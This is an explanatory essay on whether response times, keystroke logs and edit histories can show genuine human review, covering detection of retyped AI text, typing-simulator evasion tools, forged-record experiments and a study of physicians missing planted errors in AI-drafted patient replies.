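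No response time is long enough to show that the person was reading. In the search model, too, time on task could set only an upper limit on checking. Students in the quantum computing survey could leave the page while the timer ran, so the researchers call response time "an imperfect metric". A student can also look out of the window for a minute and then guess, which every rule in Leila's table would count as effort.

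Some researchers try to catch this by also setting an upper threshold, and call slower answers idle. In *Disengagement matters*, Bulut, Liu and Bulut (2026) analysed a reading test taken by 27,556 American students, with 120 short questions and a ten-second limit on each. They classed an answer as a rapid guess if it took less than 20% of the median time for that question, and as idle if it took more than 180%. For a median of three seconds, those thresholds are 0.6 and 5.4 seconds. Fewer than 2% of answers were rapid guesses, and fewer than 5% were idle.

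Nobody watched the students, so "idle" here just means slow. A struggling reader might easily need six seconds to match a word with its synonym. Bulut and colleagues partly tested this concern by comparing a scoring model that gave credit for slow correct answers with one that did not. The model that gave no credit fitted slightly better (0.959 against 0.950 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit). This is weak evidence for treating slow answers as disengaged, and the two models ranked students in nearly the same order. On a test with longer questions, the slow group would probably be even more mixed, because students could spend more of the time thinking.

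An upper threshold on response time would be especially unfair to overseers. It would flag a reviewer who spent an hour tracing a wrong figure to its source, but it would not flag Tomas's six minutes.

### Fast or unusual for good reasons

In *Re-interpreting aberrant responses in educational and psychological assessments*, Maddox and Zumbo (2026) review how testing researchers explain unusual response patterns and object to a long habit of blaming the test-taker, with labels such as careless, lazy and dishonest. A 1979 handbook, for example, includes speculation that students with one pattern of wrong answers had been "sleeping on the easy portion of the test". People may answer fast because they are experts, or because they have sensibly judged that a question is too hard to be worth the time. Many fast answers to the same question may also point to a badly designed question or a tiring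 test.

Disability is the most serious case. Difficulties with fine motor control, working memory, fatigue or anxiety can change how long someone takes and how they move through a test, and researchers studying unusual responses have almost entirely ignored them. In Indiana, 15.2% of eighth-graders in special education scored below 0.90 for effort, compared with 4.2% of other students. Response times alone can't show how much of that gap is due to students giving up, a test that served them badly, or a different way of working. An employer that applied the same threshold to its staff could end up disciplining people for a disability.

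Maddox and Zumbo propose a two-step inquiry. In the first step, investigators identify what is unusual without explaining it. In the second, they consider the person, the test and the circumstances together before deciding on a cause. Maddox's fieldwork, in which he watched people take international assessments in Mongolia and Slovenia, shows what the second step can involve. Maddox and Zumbo accept that process data can reveal disengagement and cheating, but they want a high burden of proof before anyone draws that conclusion. Their paper doesn't estimate how often a fast answer has an innocent explanation. Results from Indiana suggest that this is common among the strongest students, whose fast answers were accurate, and much rarer among weaker students, whose accuracy was near chance.

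The case for flagging rapid guesses is that ignoring them also does harm. Wise and DeMars (2010), in *Examinee Noneffort and the Validity of Program Assessment Results*, found that a modest amount of rapid guessing had a pronounced effect on the results of each of three common designs for evaluating an educational programme. Removing the unmotivated test-takers reduced the distortion. A programme might otherwise look ineffective because its students made little effort on the final test. *An Application of Item Response Time* (2006) introduced a scoring model that assumes a rapid guess has only a chance-level probability of being right, whatever the student's ability, and this made the results more accurate when guessing was present. The benefit is smaller where guessing is rare. On the reading test with the ten-second limit, six ways of scoring the fast and slow answers produced student rankings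 that correlated at about 0.90 or higher.

Much of this disagreement depends on how a flag is used. Wise and Kuhfeld describe a rapid guess as a momentary pause in measurement, and they recommend leaving such answers out when the aim is to measure what students know. A false alarm then removes one answer out of perhaps fifty. When students are required to pass the test, they would generally keep the guesses in the score and let the student bear the consequences. Neither use requires anyone to decide why the student guessed, but a flag in a personnel file requires someone to decide why the employee acted that way, so it needs the second step.

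### From test questions to AI drafts

The lower limit on reading time carries over well from tests to workplace approvals. If the sales report has 1,500 words, a quick reader at 300 words a minute needs five minutes, so a manager who approves it after 20 seconds did not read it through in that session. The 1.2 seconds per case at issue in a dispute over insurance reviews would be too short for almost any document. But the manager may have read the report earlier on paper, or opened it only to check the one figure that was wrong in the previous version.

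Test-takers also tend to switch between guessing and making an effort. Wise and Kuhfeld found that students rarely guess all the way through a test, and that they guess more on questions with a lot of reading. Even in the group that Bulut and colleagues labelled rapid guessers, most answers took long enough to suggest effort. If reviewers behave similarly, it makes more sense to ask which approvals were too fast than which people are rubber-stampers. A firm could also check whether review time rises with the length of the draft. A manager who spends 40 seconds on both two-page and twenty-page drafts is probably not reading the long ones in full.

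The evidence that very fast answers are guesses depends on knowing the right answers, so it does not carry over to approvals of AI drafts. A student who picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time, far less often than a student who knows the subject. But when errors are rare, an overseer who approves everything unread is right almost as often as a careful one. To check whether accuracy drops among fast approvals, a firm would also need someone else to establish which drafts were sound.

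Response times are also harder to calibrate for reviews of AI drafts than for test questions. Hundreds or thousands of students answer the same test question, and even a sample of 500 caused trouble for several methods in the simulations. Usually only one person reviews each AI draft. A firm can pool similar drafts, but a long time may then reflect a difficult draft rather than a careful reviewer.

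One new method seems at first to avoid the need for right answers. In *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (2026), Holopainen's team looks for the threshold at which knowing whether an answer was fast or slow reveals the most about which answer the person gave. The quantity they maximise is

I = H(answer) − H(answer | fast or slow)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. They tried it on 98 multiple-choice mathematics questions from PISA 2022, the international school survey, using the answers of Finnish students. One version needs only the option that each student chose, so it would also work on opinion surveys, which have no correct answers.

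A firm could put "approved unchanged" and "edited" in place of the answer options, but the result would be misleading. If reviewers approve 98% of drafts unchanged, the uncertainty in their decisions is only 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split, so response times can provide very little information about those decisions. Worse, typing an edit takes time, so the method would tend to find the time that separates reviewers who typed something from those who did not. It would then count an attentive reading of a sound draft as rubber-stamping.

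Test-takers also have little reason to manipulate their times. Rios and Deng consider it an advantage of response times that people presumably don't know they are being measured. But overseers who know that their employer sets a minimum review time can meet it by leaving the document open. Tomas would not need to change his habits, since his six minutes are already enough time to read the report.

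## Keystroke records of composing and copying

A keystroke log is harder to pad than a record of time on task, because leaving a document open produces no key presses. Researchers used such logs to study writing long before ChatGPT existed. Schools and testing companies now want them to distinguish composing (typing one's own text while thinking of it) from transcribing (retyping an existing text word for word). A student who retypes an AI's essay pastes nothing, and a detector that examines only the finished text may not recognize it as AI-written. The typing rhythm might still differ from that of a student who is composing.

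### How the parts of writing appear in a log

That hope rests on a psychological model that Hayes and Flower published in 1980 and Chenoweth and Hayes revised in 2003. *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) explains that the revised model divides writing into four processes. The proposer comes up with an idea, the translator finds words and a sentence structure for it, the transcriber moves the fingers to type it, whether the writer is composing or copying, and the evaluator checks the result and changes it. The processes run at almost the same time and interrupt one another, so a log does not divide neatly into stages.

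Hao and Fauss (2024) point out in *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* that someone who retypes a text may not need the proposer or the translator at all, and makes less use of the evaluator. Both work at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL and GRE. In *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing*, their ETS colleagues Deane, Roth et al. (2018) had already worked out what traces each process should leave in the keystroke record.

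| Process | Expected trace when composing | Expected trace when transcribing |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Long pauses, especially before the first word | None |
| Translator | Pauses before words and sentences, then a burst of typing | None, though glances at the source also cause pauses before words |
| Transcriber | Short gaps between the letters of a word | Gaps between letters, somewhat longer |
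| Evaluator | Deletions, rewording and jumps back to earlier text | Quick corrections of typing errors |

Software measures pauses and bursts in these traces. A pause is any gap between key presses longer than a set threshold. Researchers often use a threshold of 0.2 seconds, which filters out most gaps due only to finger speed, or two seconds, which they associate with planning and revising. A burst is a stretch of typing that ends with a long pause or a revision.

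Suppose Leila types "Homework takes time ", pauses for three seconds, and types "and it bores people". She then deletes the last two words and types "rarely helps". Her log contains one long pause, which ends a burst of 20 characters, and one revision. She typed 51 characters to produce a 39-character sentence, so the finished text is 76% as long as what she typed. If she had retyped the same sentence from a screen without mistakes, the figure would have been 100%.

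### One pause, many causes

Researchers who use these measures have long warned against reading them too literally. The main evidence for the proposer is a lack of typing, but Deane and colleagues acknowledge that a long pause may instead come from boredom, distraction or frustration. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features* notes that early work attributed many process measures to several interacting causes, some in the writer's mind and some in the situation.

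The task also changes what a measure means. A pause before a word may mean that a writer is looking for the right expression if she is composing, or for her place in the source text if she is transcribing. If she copies a long quotation into her own essay, the log will contain both kinds of pause.

A teacher also can't simply compare a suspicious log with the student's earlier ones. In research that Deane and colleagues summarise, people wrote pairs of essays on different topics in response to similar prompts. Burst length was fairly stable between essays, with a median correlation of 0.69. The length of pauses between sentences, when a writer might be planning what comes next, had a median correlation of only 0.21.

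To see how much the task affects typing, Deane and colleagues studied 463 eighth-graders at an American school who retyped an article about *Huckleberry Finn*, drafted an essay on whether schools should sell junk food, and later edited it. When retyping, the students typed fairly slowly, spent little time in long pauses except between words, and made only local corrections. When drafting, they typed more fluently, paused longer at the start of words and sentences, and backspaced often. When editing, they mostly paused for a very long time and then jumped to another part of the text.

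The comparison of retyping with drafting is valuable because the same students did both. Some of the slow typing may still have come from inexperience, since the retyping exercise was also their introduction to the software. The contrast between drafting and editing is less reliable. Many students did not keep to the assigned stage, so the team replayed the logs and sorted them by hand, partly by how much new text the student had added. The sorting itself therefore created some of the difference between the two groups.

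### From short emails to 99% accuracy

Conijn, Roeser and Van Zaanen (2019) tried to distinguish composing from copying automatically. They used an existing collection in which 36 people had typed 416 short emails of their own and 338 copies of one short fable. A model based on pauses, corrections and word length classified 78% of the texts correctly, compared with 55% for labelling every text an email. Pauses were the strongest indicator. People writing emails paused longer before a word, but less within it or after it. Participants copied the fable about nine times each on average, so some may have been typing it partly from memory by the end.

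Trezise and colleagues then studied essays, asking 62 participants to write one, retype it, and then retype someone else's. According to Crossley and colleagues, free writing produced fewer words per minute, shorter bursts, longer pauses, and faster and more variable deletions. The second task matters when these logs are used as evidence, because a person who drafts by hand and then types up the result is transcribing, even though every idea and word is their own.

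Crossley and colleagues ran a much larger study. Before ChatGPT's release, they paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to write 4,992 argumentative essays, each in 30 minutes. They chose 500 with high marks, since good essays would resemble AI output more closely, and had other workers retype them. Each essay appeared beside an empty box, with instructions to copy it word for word.

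The team derived 155 measures from the logs and kept 65 after removing those with missing values or heavy overlap. They trained several models on 70% of the logs and tested them on the other 30%. The best was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It classified 297 of 300 test essays correctly, or 99%, and even the weakest model reached 96%. These are the averages for some of the measures that contributed most:

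| Measure | Composed | Transcribed |
|---|---|---|
| Average pause, counting gaps over 0.2 seconds | 1.65 s | 0.75 s |
| Total time in pauses of two seconds or more | 16.8 min | 8.5 min |
| Average pause before a sentence | 12.7 s | 3.9 s |
| Characters inserted into earlier text | 308 | 11 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Finished text as a share of text typed | 82% | 95% |
| Number of pauses within words | 409 | 765 |

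The results from the emails and the eighth-graders explain the odd-looking last row. People who transcribe tend to type each word more haltingly, perhaps because they can hold only part of the source in memory, but they seldom stop for long. The comparison can therefore reverse depending on whether a researcher uses the median or the mean. The median pause before a word was longer for transcribers (0.57 seconds against 0.43), but the mean was longer for composers (1.40 against 0.99) because they sometimes stopped for a very long time.

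Composers also varied widely in how many characters they inserted. The standard deviation was 344, larger than the average of 308, so many of them must have inserted far fewer than average.

The paper's table counts one composed essay that the model misclassified as a transcription, but its discussion describes two. One of the two writers made no insertions and the other made three, and one of them deleted nothing. Neither essay contained spelling or grammar errors. Crossley and colleagues suggest that GPT-3, which was already available, may have written the essays, or that the writers planned carefully and then typed cleanly. So the model either detected cheating that the researchers had missed or misclassified unusually fluent writers, and the logs are not enough to determine which.

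### Why the 99% may not carry over

In that experiment, different people composed and transcribed, and typing varies greatly from person to person. In a 2008 experiment by Grabowski, 32 students typed a nursery rhyme from memory, copied a historical text and described their route to the university. Their typing speeds within words correlated above 0.90 across the three tasks. In *Benchmark Keystroke Biometrics Accuracy From High-Stakes Writing Tasks* (2021), Choi and colleagues used logs from 3,110 people who had taken the same writing test twice. Their model could tell whether one person or two had written a pair of essays with an equal error rate of 4.7%, which is the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

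A model that appears to distinguish between tasks can therefore be distinguishing between groups of people. Crossley's composers needed a higher approval rating from earlier jobs than the transcribers did (98% against 95%). The team then picked the composers who wrote the best essays, but did not select the transcribers for their writing. The studies in which the same people did both tasks suggest that a real difference between the tasks would remain, but a model relying on that difference alone might well be less than 99% accurate.

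The instructions also made the transcribers unusually easy to recognise. They had to copy verbatim, without using a spelling checker or doing anything else at the same time. The team discarded logs that showed pasting or irrelevant activity, and transcriptions that strayed too far from the original. A student copying from a phone might answer a message, skip a paragraph, or change a word that sounds too grand. People who reword the text as they type, as in the paraphrasing task of *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (2025), need the translator again, so their logs should look more like those of composers.

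Above all, none of the transcribers was trying to pass as an author, so they had no reason to pause before a sentence or delete a phrase and retype it.

Even without deception, a change of conditions can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024), a model for distinguishing unaided from AI-assisted writing was right 75% to 86% of the time when trained and tested under matching conditions. When the conditions differed, its accuracy ranged from 52%, barely better than chance, to 81%.

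*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) proposes checking whether a writer pauses longer before more difficult content. It uses a rank correlation, which would be 1 if the longest pauses always came before the hardest words and 0 if there were no relation. Condrey puts the correlation at 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for transcribing. The abstract of the original version gives an accuracy of 85% to 95%, but this was an analytical estimate under stated assumptions, not a measurement.

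A later version of the paper replaces the estimate with a test on essays by 4,971 writers. A model using seven features gave a genuine log a better score than a false one 83% of the time. That would correspond to an accuracy of about 75% on an even mix of genuine and false logs if the scores followed two bell curves of equal width. Condrey says a study in which the same people both compose and transcribe remains future work.

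### Results from real examinations

Testing companies have better evidence because some test-takers actually cheat. Many now take exams at home, where a helper or second device can be out of the camera's view. Hao and Fauss report that ETS's keystroke models detected copying with over 95% accuracy in a controlled experiment and non-authentic text with over 90% accuracy in a large-scale assessment.

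Duolingo has published more detail about its own English test, which gives people five minutes to write a response and prevents pasting. Anyone using a chatbot's answer therefore has to retype it. In *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses from real test-takers. They had 12,000 responses from sessions in which human proctors had confirmed outside help, and 126,000 from sessions in which the proctors found nothing wrong. The model received the timing of each key press and whether it added, deleted or moved something, but not which letter the person typed.

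Given a random copied response and a random genuine one, Duolingo's best model ranks the copied one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. That seems close to the Mechanical Turk result, but when the model is set to flag only 1% of genuine responses, it catches just 41% of copied ones. Models that used only totals and averages, such as the number of deletions and the average pause, caught 11% to 13%. Crossley's model used similar measures, although its essays were far longer and provided more data.

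Suppose 200 of 10,000 test-takers copy. At that setting, the best model would flag 83 copiers and 98 honest test-takers, so fewer than half of the flags would be right, even with a likelihood ratio of 41. The lack of a flag would be weak evidence of honesty, because the model misses 59% of the copiers.

The sessions labeled as copying in Duolingo's data come only from people who were caught. Proctors confirmed each case with an AI-text detector and video evidence, so we can infer little from the 41% about people who can evade both. Some of their sessions may be among the supposedly clean ones, which would make the model look worse than it is.

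### Who gets flagged by mistake

A false-alarm rate of 1% overall can hide large differences between groups. Niu and colleagues checked their model on clean sessions from seven large regions and found that it correctly passed 97.2% to 99.8% of them, depending on the region, a difference they describe as small. But the model wrongly flagged 2.8% of clean sessions from Eastern Asia and 1.5% from Southern Asia, compared with no more than 0.5% from any other region and only 0.2% from Northern America. An honest test-taker in Eastern Asia was thus about twelve times as likely to be flagged as one in Northern America.

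Undetected copying might explain part of that gap, although the team filtered the clean sessions to reduce such copying. The analysis does not separate people by first language, so it cannot show whether language, keyboards or something else is responsible. Niu and colleagues want a human to confirm every case before the company acts. But they acknowledge that nobody can interpret the model's output, so a proctor who receives a flag has no explanation to check.

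Condrey summarises a 2024 ETS fairness study by Jiang and colleagues, in which keystroke models showed negligible differences between demographic groups, apart from small effects of gender. Results for one company's model and customers may not hold for another's.

Neither study shows what happens to people who type in unusual ways, and Condrey lists many such groups. A two-finger typist may stop within a word to find a key, and someone writing in a second language may hesitate over individual words even when copying, so their transcription could pass for composition. Motor impairments can make typing slow and irregular for reasons unrelated to thought. Screen readers add delays, and a person who dictates produces no keystrokes for the first draft. Correlating each writer's pauses with the difficulty of their own text should help with slow typists, because it does not compare their speed with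 anybody else's. It would not help people who dictate, so Condrey wants institutions to offer alternatives such as an oral defence, and not to penalise people who decline the logging.

### What an overseer's log would contain

Overseeing an AI draft is more like the eighth-graders' editing than like drafting or transcribing. The overseer's log will be mostly long pauses with an occasional correction. Duolingo's team excluded responses under 100 characters, and Ruth typed nothing in the sales report, so a model of this kind would have nothing to classify.

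More typing would not necessarily help, because all these studies are about who produced the words. The Mechanical Turk workers retyped essays of about 365 words, but the experiment did not test whether they had followed the argument, and they may not have needed to. In the classic account of copy typing, the typist repeatedly loads the next word into memory and types it, which requires reading the words but not evaluating the claims. Tomas could retype the whole sales report this way and still not know that the total was wrong.

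A firm could instead require each overseer to explain the approval in a few hundred words, and could keep the keystroke log. The log might offer some evidence that Tomas had composed the explanation himself rather than retyped a chatbot's. Somebody who knew the figures would still have to read the explanation to judge whether he had understood the report.

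## Faked and coached writing records

Crossley and colleagues' model separated transcribed essays from composed ones with 99% accuracy, but the transcribers had nothing to gain by looking like authors. A student whose teacher checks the version history does, as does an overseer whose employer checks how long she spent on a report. People who know that someone will inspect the record may start producing it for the inspector, either in addition to doing the work or instead of doing it.

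### Imitation typing is on sale

By mid-2026, companies were advertising typing simulators to students. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes tools that make an AI-written essay look as if someone had typed it at a human pace, with invented typos, deletions and revisions. Promotional videos for them are widespread on TikTok and YouTube, some without an "ad" label. Students want these tools because many teachers now check a document's version history for a thousand words appearing all at once.

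Some companies sell detection software to schools and also make software that helps students evade it. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, quotes the head of education at one of them, who called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end". *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (The Star, 2026) cites surveys showing that about two-thirds of American students regularly use AI for schoolwork, though many of them may not want to hide it. All three articles draw on one New York Times investigation. They show that the tools are on sale, but not how many students use them or how often they work.

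Honest students also make records specifically to defend themselves. *A new headache for honest students* (The Star, 2025) describes students who record their screens for hours while doing homework, in case someone accuses them of using AI. One of them, Leigh Burrell, had received a zero on an assignment worth 15% of her grade because her professor believed that AI had written it. An elaborate record shows that a student expected to be challenged, and both honest and dishonest students have reason to expect that.

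### Forged records against a detector

In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Atharva Mehta, Rajesh Kumar and colleagues tested how well forgery works. They first trained detectors on four sets of ordinary keystroke logs, including two they had collected themselves.

| Data set | People | Genuine writing | Copied or assisted writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stony Brook | 196 | Restaurant reviews and political opinions | Their own earlier texts, retyped |
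| Buffalo | 157 | Opinions, descriptions and emails | Parts of a Steve Jobs speech, retyped |
| Transcribed | 34 | Answers to factual and opinion questions | ChatGPT's answers, retyped |
| Paraphrased | 90 | Answers to two questions about language models | Answers from ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, reworded |

Only 124 of the 477 participants used AI text. The Stony Brook participants retyped their own writing, so a model trained on their logs learns to recognise retyping rather than cheating. In the two newer sets, everyone wrote unaided in the first session and with AI in the second, so practice may account for some of the difference.

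The team compared three models. LightGBM and CatBoost combine many decision trees and use summary measures, such as the average time between two particular keys. TypeNet is a neural network that processes the sequence of key presses and predicts whether two samples came from the same kind of writing.

Mehta and colleagues give F1 scores of 64% to 96% for writers and texts that the models had never seen. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that were copied or assisted with the share of copied or assisted texts that the model flagged. If half the texts are copied or assisted, a program that flags every text scores 67%, which is higher than the bottom of that range. The detailed results don't quite match the summary range. For unseen writers across all four data sets, the two tree models reached 97% and TypeNet only 68.5%.

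In separate tests on the two sets with AI text, the tree models did worse than that and TypeNet did better. On retyped ChatGPT answers, the tree models scored about 91% and 90%, and TypeNet 82%. On paraphrased answers, the tree models scored 76% and TypeNet 87%. TypeNet missed about 17% of the paraphrased answers and wrongly flagged about 17% of the genuine ones. If those rates held in a class where one student in twenty had paraphrased a chatbot, only about one flag in five would be correct.

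The models could also fail without any deception. When LightGBM was trained on the two older data sets and tested on the two with AI text, one of its error rates was 95% and the other 1%, yet its F1 score was still 72%. The paper labels the two kinds of error inconsistently, so it is unclear whether the model flagged nearly all the honest writers or passed nearly all the assisted ones.

Methods that used only the finished text generally did worse. DetectGPT, a detector from 2023, scored 7.5% on retyped answers and 10.9% on paraphrased ones when applied to long passages. Applied sentence by sentence, it scored 60.5% on retyped answers and 41.1% on paraphrased ones. The language model Llama 3.3, given six labelled examples and tidied text, scored 83.1% on whole retyped answers but only 55.5% on whole paraphrased ones. These methods are weak by current standards, and the team left out a stronger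 OpenAI model because of its cost.

Human readers did no better. Forty-four people from university campuses, including 14 classed as experts, each judged 40 samples. Their F1 scores ranged from 40% to 48% depending on the task, below the 50% expected from guessing by coin flip if half the samples were assisted. The experts scored 45.5% and the others 42.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

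For the deception tests, Mehta and colleagues assumed that students might change how they type but could not tamper with the logging. That assumption is reasonable for a locked-down exam computer but much less so for a student's own laptop. It is also hard to reconcile with the tests, which gave the detectors keystroke records that nobody had typed. A school would first have to ask how such a record could get into its system.

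The team produced two kinds of forgery, tailored to the individual student and generic. LightGBM passed 97% of the forged records as genuine and CatBoost passed 93% to 97%, compared with error rates of 13.5% and 14.9% on ordinary records. TypeNet passed none, although it had the highest error rate of the three on ordinary records, at 29.2%.

The team then retrained the two tree models with examples of the forgeries, and neither model passed any forged records afterwards. But this result applies only to the forgery method the team had designed, and a school can't collect examples of a method it hasn't noticed yet. The published results after retraining cover only forged records, so they don't show whether the models began to flag more honest writers.

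Kumar sounds more confident that typing patterns are hard to forge than these results justify. In *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty* (Ferlazzo, 2026), he calls them "far, far harder to imitate". That may be true for a person trying to change their own typing, but two of his three models accepted nearly every forgery as genuine until they were given examples. He is more cautious about using the method, and thinks it needs testing outside the laboratory and isn't ready to decide misconduct cases on its own.

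Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, concluded that typing rhythm can confirm that a human typed a text but not that the human originated it. Condrey works at Writerslogic and has proposed a competing check that links pauses to content, so he has an interest in showing that rhythm alone is not enough.

### Writers who expect a detector

Many people who shape their record will not forge anything. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people each write one short opinion piece in favour of remote work and one against. All could use the same AI chatbot. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse what they submitted, and nine did not.

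Tabach then showed pairs of pieces, one from each group, to 251 judges and asked which one a human had written. The judges did not know that both writers had access to a chatbot. They chose the warned writer's piece in 54% of 1,999 comparisons.

That result is fragile, because all the comparisons involve the same 41 pieces. The study's p-value of 0.0002 was calculated as if the judgments were independent, which Tabach acknowledges is not the case. Judges chose some pieces about 30% of the time and others more than 70%, a much larger difference than the one between the two groups. One warned writer never sent the chatbot a message, and judges chose that writer's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without that writer, the overall figure falls to about 52%. Tabach also assigned people to the two groups alternately rather than at random, and some dropped out before finishing.

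The writers' logs are more relevant to process traces than the judges' choices are. Warned writers spent a median of about 11 minutes on each piece, compared with nine for the others, and exchanged slightly more messages with the chatbot. But most writers in both groups submitted AI text almost word for word. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy of a chatbot reply, the median was 0.95 for warned writers and 0.98 for the rest. A teacher who looked only at time and activity would have credited the warned group with more effort, although their finished pieces contained nearly as much of the chatbot's wording as the other group's.

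This evidence about coached behaviour is only suggestive, because nobody in the experiment was coached. The notice did not tell writers what to change, and they faced no penalty if the tool flagged them. They may have spent the extra two minutes on real thought. A writer who spends ten minutes getting the chatbot to improve an argument and then pastes the result gets the same overlap score as one who pastes the first draft. With so few writers, the difference in time could also be due to chance. People who were clearly told what a good record looks like and had something to lose would probably change their records more, but the experiment can't show by how much.

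### What each trace costs to fake

A trace is useful evidence of judgment only if it is harder to produce without judgment. None of these studies compares the main traces directly, so the order below is based partly on reasoning.

| Trace, from cheapest to most costly | Cost to someone who is not judging the work | Basis for its place |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Almost none | Reasoning |
| Number of edits | A few needless changes | Reasoning, with press reports of tools that supply them |
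| Typing rhythm | Retyping the whole text, or the price of imitation software | Experiments with forged records, and press reports |
| Coherent changes of meaning across versions | Probably some understanding of the text | Reasoning, with indirect evidence that the cost is falling |

Elapsed time is the easiest part of a writing record to fake because it accumulates without any work. Software that detects when the writer leaves the window makes faking it slightly harder, but a person can still sit in front of a document without reading it.

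Edits take slightly more effort to fake because a person or software has to make them. Their size and timing are more informative than their number. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) compared 1,447 real sessions, in which people wrote with optional AI suggestions, with 400 simulated sessions, in which someone pasted in almost an entire AI text and then polished it lightly. Their classifier caught nearly all the simulated sessions and wrongly flagged one real session. It also caught 82.5% of a disguised version of the simulated sessions.

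That makes crude faking risky for a student, but Davalos and Zhang acknowledge that careful retyping would escape a check based only on timing. Innocent work can also look like pasting, such as when someone drafts in another program, dictates, or starts from a teacher's template. Their method could barely separate ordinary collaboration with an AI from nearly unaided writing, even though about 93% of the AI's characters remained in the final documents. This kind of check is even less useful to an employer that asked for an AI draft, since the employer would learn nothing about Ruth or Tomas from finding a large block of AI text.

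Without special software, typing rhythm clearly takes more effort to fake than a few edits. Retyping a 500-word essay at 50 words a minute takes ten minutes. With imitation software, the two may be equally easy to fake, because the same subscription supplies both. The forgery experiment suggests that some detectors would then miss nearly all the fakes until their makers had examples to train on. The second and third places in the ranking may therefore become tied as such software spreads.

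Suppose a record shows a writer making a claim, later limiting it to one region, and then rewriting the conclusion to match. It seems difficult to invent that history without following the argument. Condrey argues that content-linked signals are harder to forge because the right pause or revision depends on the meaning of the text. His test doesn't establish this. Its false logs did include deliberate forgeries, but the two measures that contributed most to his model covered only the pattern of gaps between key presses.

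AI may also make revision histories easier to fake. *ScholaWrite* (2025) trained a language model on logs of real scholarly writing, which brought its edits closer to human ones in content and position. *Reviser* (2026) describes a model that writes by inserting, moving and deleting text instead of working from left to right, though it was trained on artificial sequences rather than human keystrokes. Neither model was built to deceive anyone, so both are only indirect evidence about forgery. Still, faking a believable revision history will probably take less effort than it did when only people could revise.

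Even a real edit to a text's meaning is limited evidence of judgment. The log may show that Tomas corrected the sales forecast, but not whether he found the problem himself or accepted a second chatbot's suggestion.

### When the record becomes the target

A firm can also make a trace unreliable without anyone forging it, by rewarding people for producing it. Suppose that 60% of genuine reviews at Ruth's firm last at least ten minutes, compared with 10% of rubber stamps. A review that long is then six times as likely from someone exercising judgment as from someone rubber-stamping. The firm notices this and makes ten minutes the minimum. If 95% of genuine reviews and 90% of rubber stamps now last that long, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.06, and meeting the minimum is almost worthless as evidence.

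This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people have to aim for it. Constantin makes a similar argument about schools, which made grades the goal long before students could use AI to get them very efficiently.

The minimum might help, since a reviewer who has to keep a report open for ten minutes may get bored and read it. But it can also make a careful reviewer miss more errors. Suppose Ruth has an hour for six reports. Five are routine, each with a 1% chance of containing an error, and the sixth covers a new market and has a 50% chance. In the search model, with a mean of five minutes to find an error, she could spend 20 minutes on the risky report and eight on each of the others. Over a thousand such hours, she would miss about 19 errors. If the rule makes her spend exactly ten minutes on each, she would miss about 74,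 despite a perfect compliance record.

Scoring people on edits would probably be worse, because it encourages pointless changes that can damage a sound draft. Tomas could satisfy the firm by replacing "large" with "substantial".

No experiment described here scored overseers on minutes or edits, so how strongly they would respond to such scoring is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Tabach's warned writers, who spent longer but still relied on the chatbot about as much, and who had no incentive to impress anyone. Overseers also have some reasons not to game the numbers, including professional pride and the risk that a bad error will eventually be traced to the person who signed.

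Davalos and Zhang recommend that schools tell students in advance what the software logs and show them the same timeline their instructor sees. They want instructors to use a flag to start a conversation rather than to decide a case. Disclosing what is logged makes monitoring fair, but it also shows people what to imitate, so a firm might try to protect its measures by keeping them secret. One compromise is to disclose the logging but attach no score to it, and to ask the person about the work if a record looks strange.

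Condrey hopes that several checks together could make faking an essay's writing record take almost as much effort as writing the essay, so that a student might as well write it. This hope doesn't carry over to oversight, where someone who honestly reviews the work may leave almost no record. If Tomas's record showed ten minutes of review and a dozen moved commas, it would look better than Ruth's, but he would still have approved a wrong total.

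## Experiments that plant errors in AI drafts

The surest way to find out whether Tomas would approve a report with a wrong total is to give him one. Researchers who do this can also test the process trace by comparing the records of people who caught the error with those of people who missed it.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

More than 100 American health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. Biro and colleagues published a simulation of this work in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained an error, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient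 portal messages* lists them:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. Only five addressed the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

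The physicians' edits show that changing a draft doesn't prove the editor understood it. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since 13 to 15 left the error in, four to eight must have edited the draft and still missed the error.

An edit is still some evidence that a physician caught the error. Everyone who corrected an error had to edit the draft, while between 31% and 53% of those who missed the error also edited. Physicians who caught the error were therefore about two to three times as likely to edit as those who missed it. But 36% to 62% of the edited drafts still contained the error.

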